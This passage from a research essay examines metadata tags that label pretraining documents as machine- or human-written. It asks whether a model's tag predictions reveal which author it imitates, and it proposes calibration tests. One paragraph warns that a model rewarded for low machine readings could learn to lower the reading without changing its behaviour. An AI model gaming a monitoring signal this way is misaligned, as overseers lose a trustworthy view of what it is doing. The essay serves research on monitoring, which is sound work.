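A reading is useful only if it matches the author the model then imitates. An ordinary sentence about authorship is a poor guide to that author. For example, the GPT-3.5 model that named "an AI writer" for Hubinger and colleagues was predicting the text of a page, and a page credited to an invented reporter carries a person's name. A metadata block avoids this problem because the developer fills it in, so its errors come from the labelling rule.

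The first test is calibration. Of the documents the model gives a 90 percent probability of a machine tag, about 90 percent should have one. Dearnaley suggests having a model label a sample of its pretraining data and comparing its labels with the original classifier's. Documents held out of training would make a stricter test, because a model may have memorised the tags it was trained on.

Agreement with the classifier could also mean that the model has learned the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier mislabels formal human prose as machine text, a model that is well calibrated to those labels will do the same. The developer therefore needs audited documents here too, including demanding ones, because a model can be calibrated on ordinary web pages and still be badly wrong about a prompt for research that nobody has written.

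Even a reading that identifies every existing author correctly might not predict which author the model imitates in its own continuations, because predicting a tag and choosing the next word are different outputs. Researchers could test this with the planted habit from the experiment proposed earlier. They would take a reading of the next segment's author at the end of each prompt, generate a continuation in which the habit could appear, and group the results by reading. If machine authors always show the habit, human authors never do, and the labels are accurate, the habit should appear in about 80 percent of the continuations whose reading was 80 percent machine. If it appeared equally often in every group, the reading would give no information about whom the model was imitating.

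### Later training and the open questions

Assistant training can cause a model's tag predictions to stop matching how it writes. If the training conversations contain no metadata blocks, this training doesn't teach the model to update its tag predictions, so they may still reflect how the base model wrote. If the conversations contain blocks that mark every reply as machine-written, the model may predict a machine author for any reply, even one that reads as human-written.

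Rewarding a model for low machine readings would be worse, because the model could learn to lower the reading without changing the author it imitates. Dearnaley gives a similar warning about using classifiers as a training signal. A developer could instead have a saved copy of the base model read the assistant's outputs, but the copy would then act as a detector, and its reading would not show which author the assistant was imitating.

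Hubinger and colleagues listed several open questions about metadata in 2023. Researchers have since shown that putting a tag in the prompt changes what a model writes, at least for tags that describe web address, topic, quality or harm.

A tag naming a reliable source may make a model more accurate, but the evidence is partial. The trivia site's address, which helped Gao and colleagues' model with common-sense questions, also raised its scores on three other sets of questions by 1.1 to 4.0 points, while 4chan's address lowered its scores on all four. The trivia site may have helped because its pages resemble the test questions, not because they are reliable.

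They also asked whether a model's predictions about metadata could show what it is trying to predict. CTRL's rankings show that a model can estimate a text's source, and the harm tag shows that such estimates can be useful, but neither experiment tested authorship. No one appears to have tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the tags a model predicts, either.

Developers might be able to identify and tag model outputs in the pretraining corpus, then use the probability a trained model assigns to the tag to tell when it is imitating another model. No published experiment seems to have tried this. An AI company could start with its own older models, since it can keep exact records of what they wrote.
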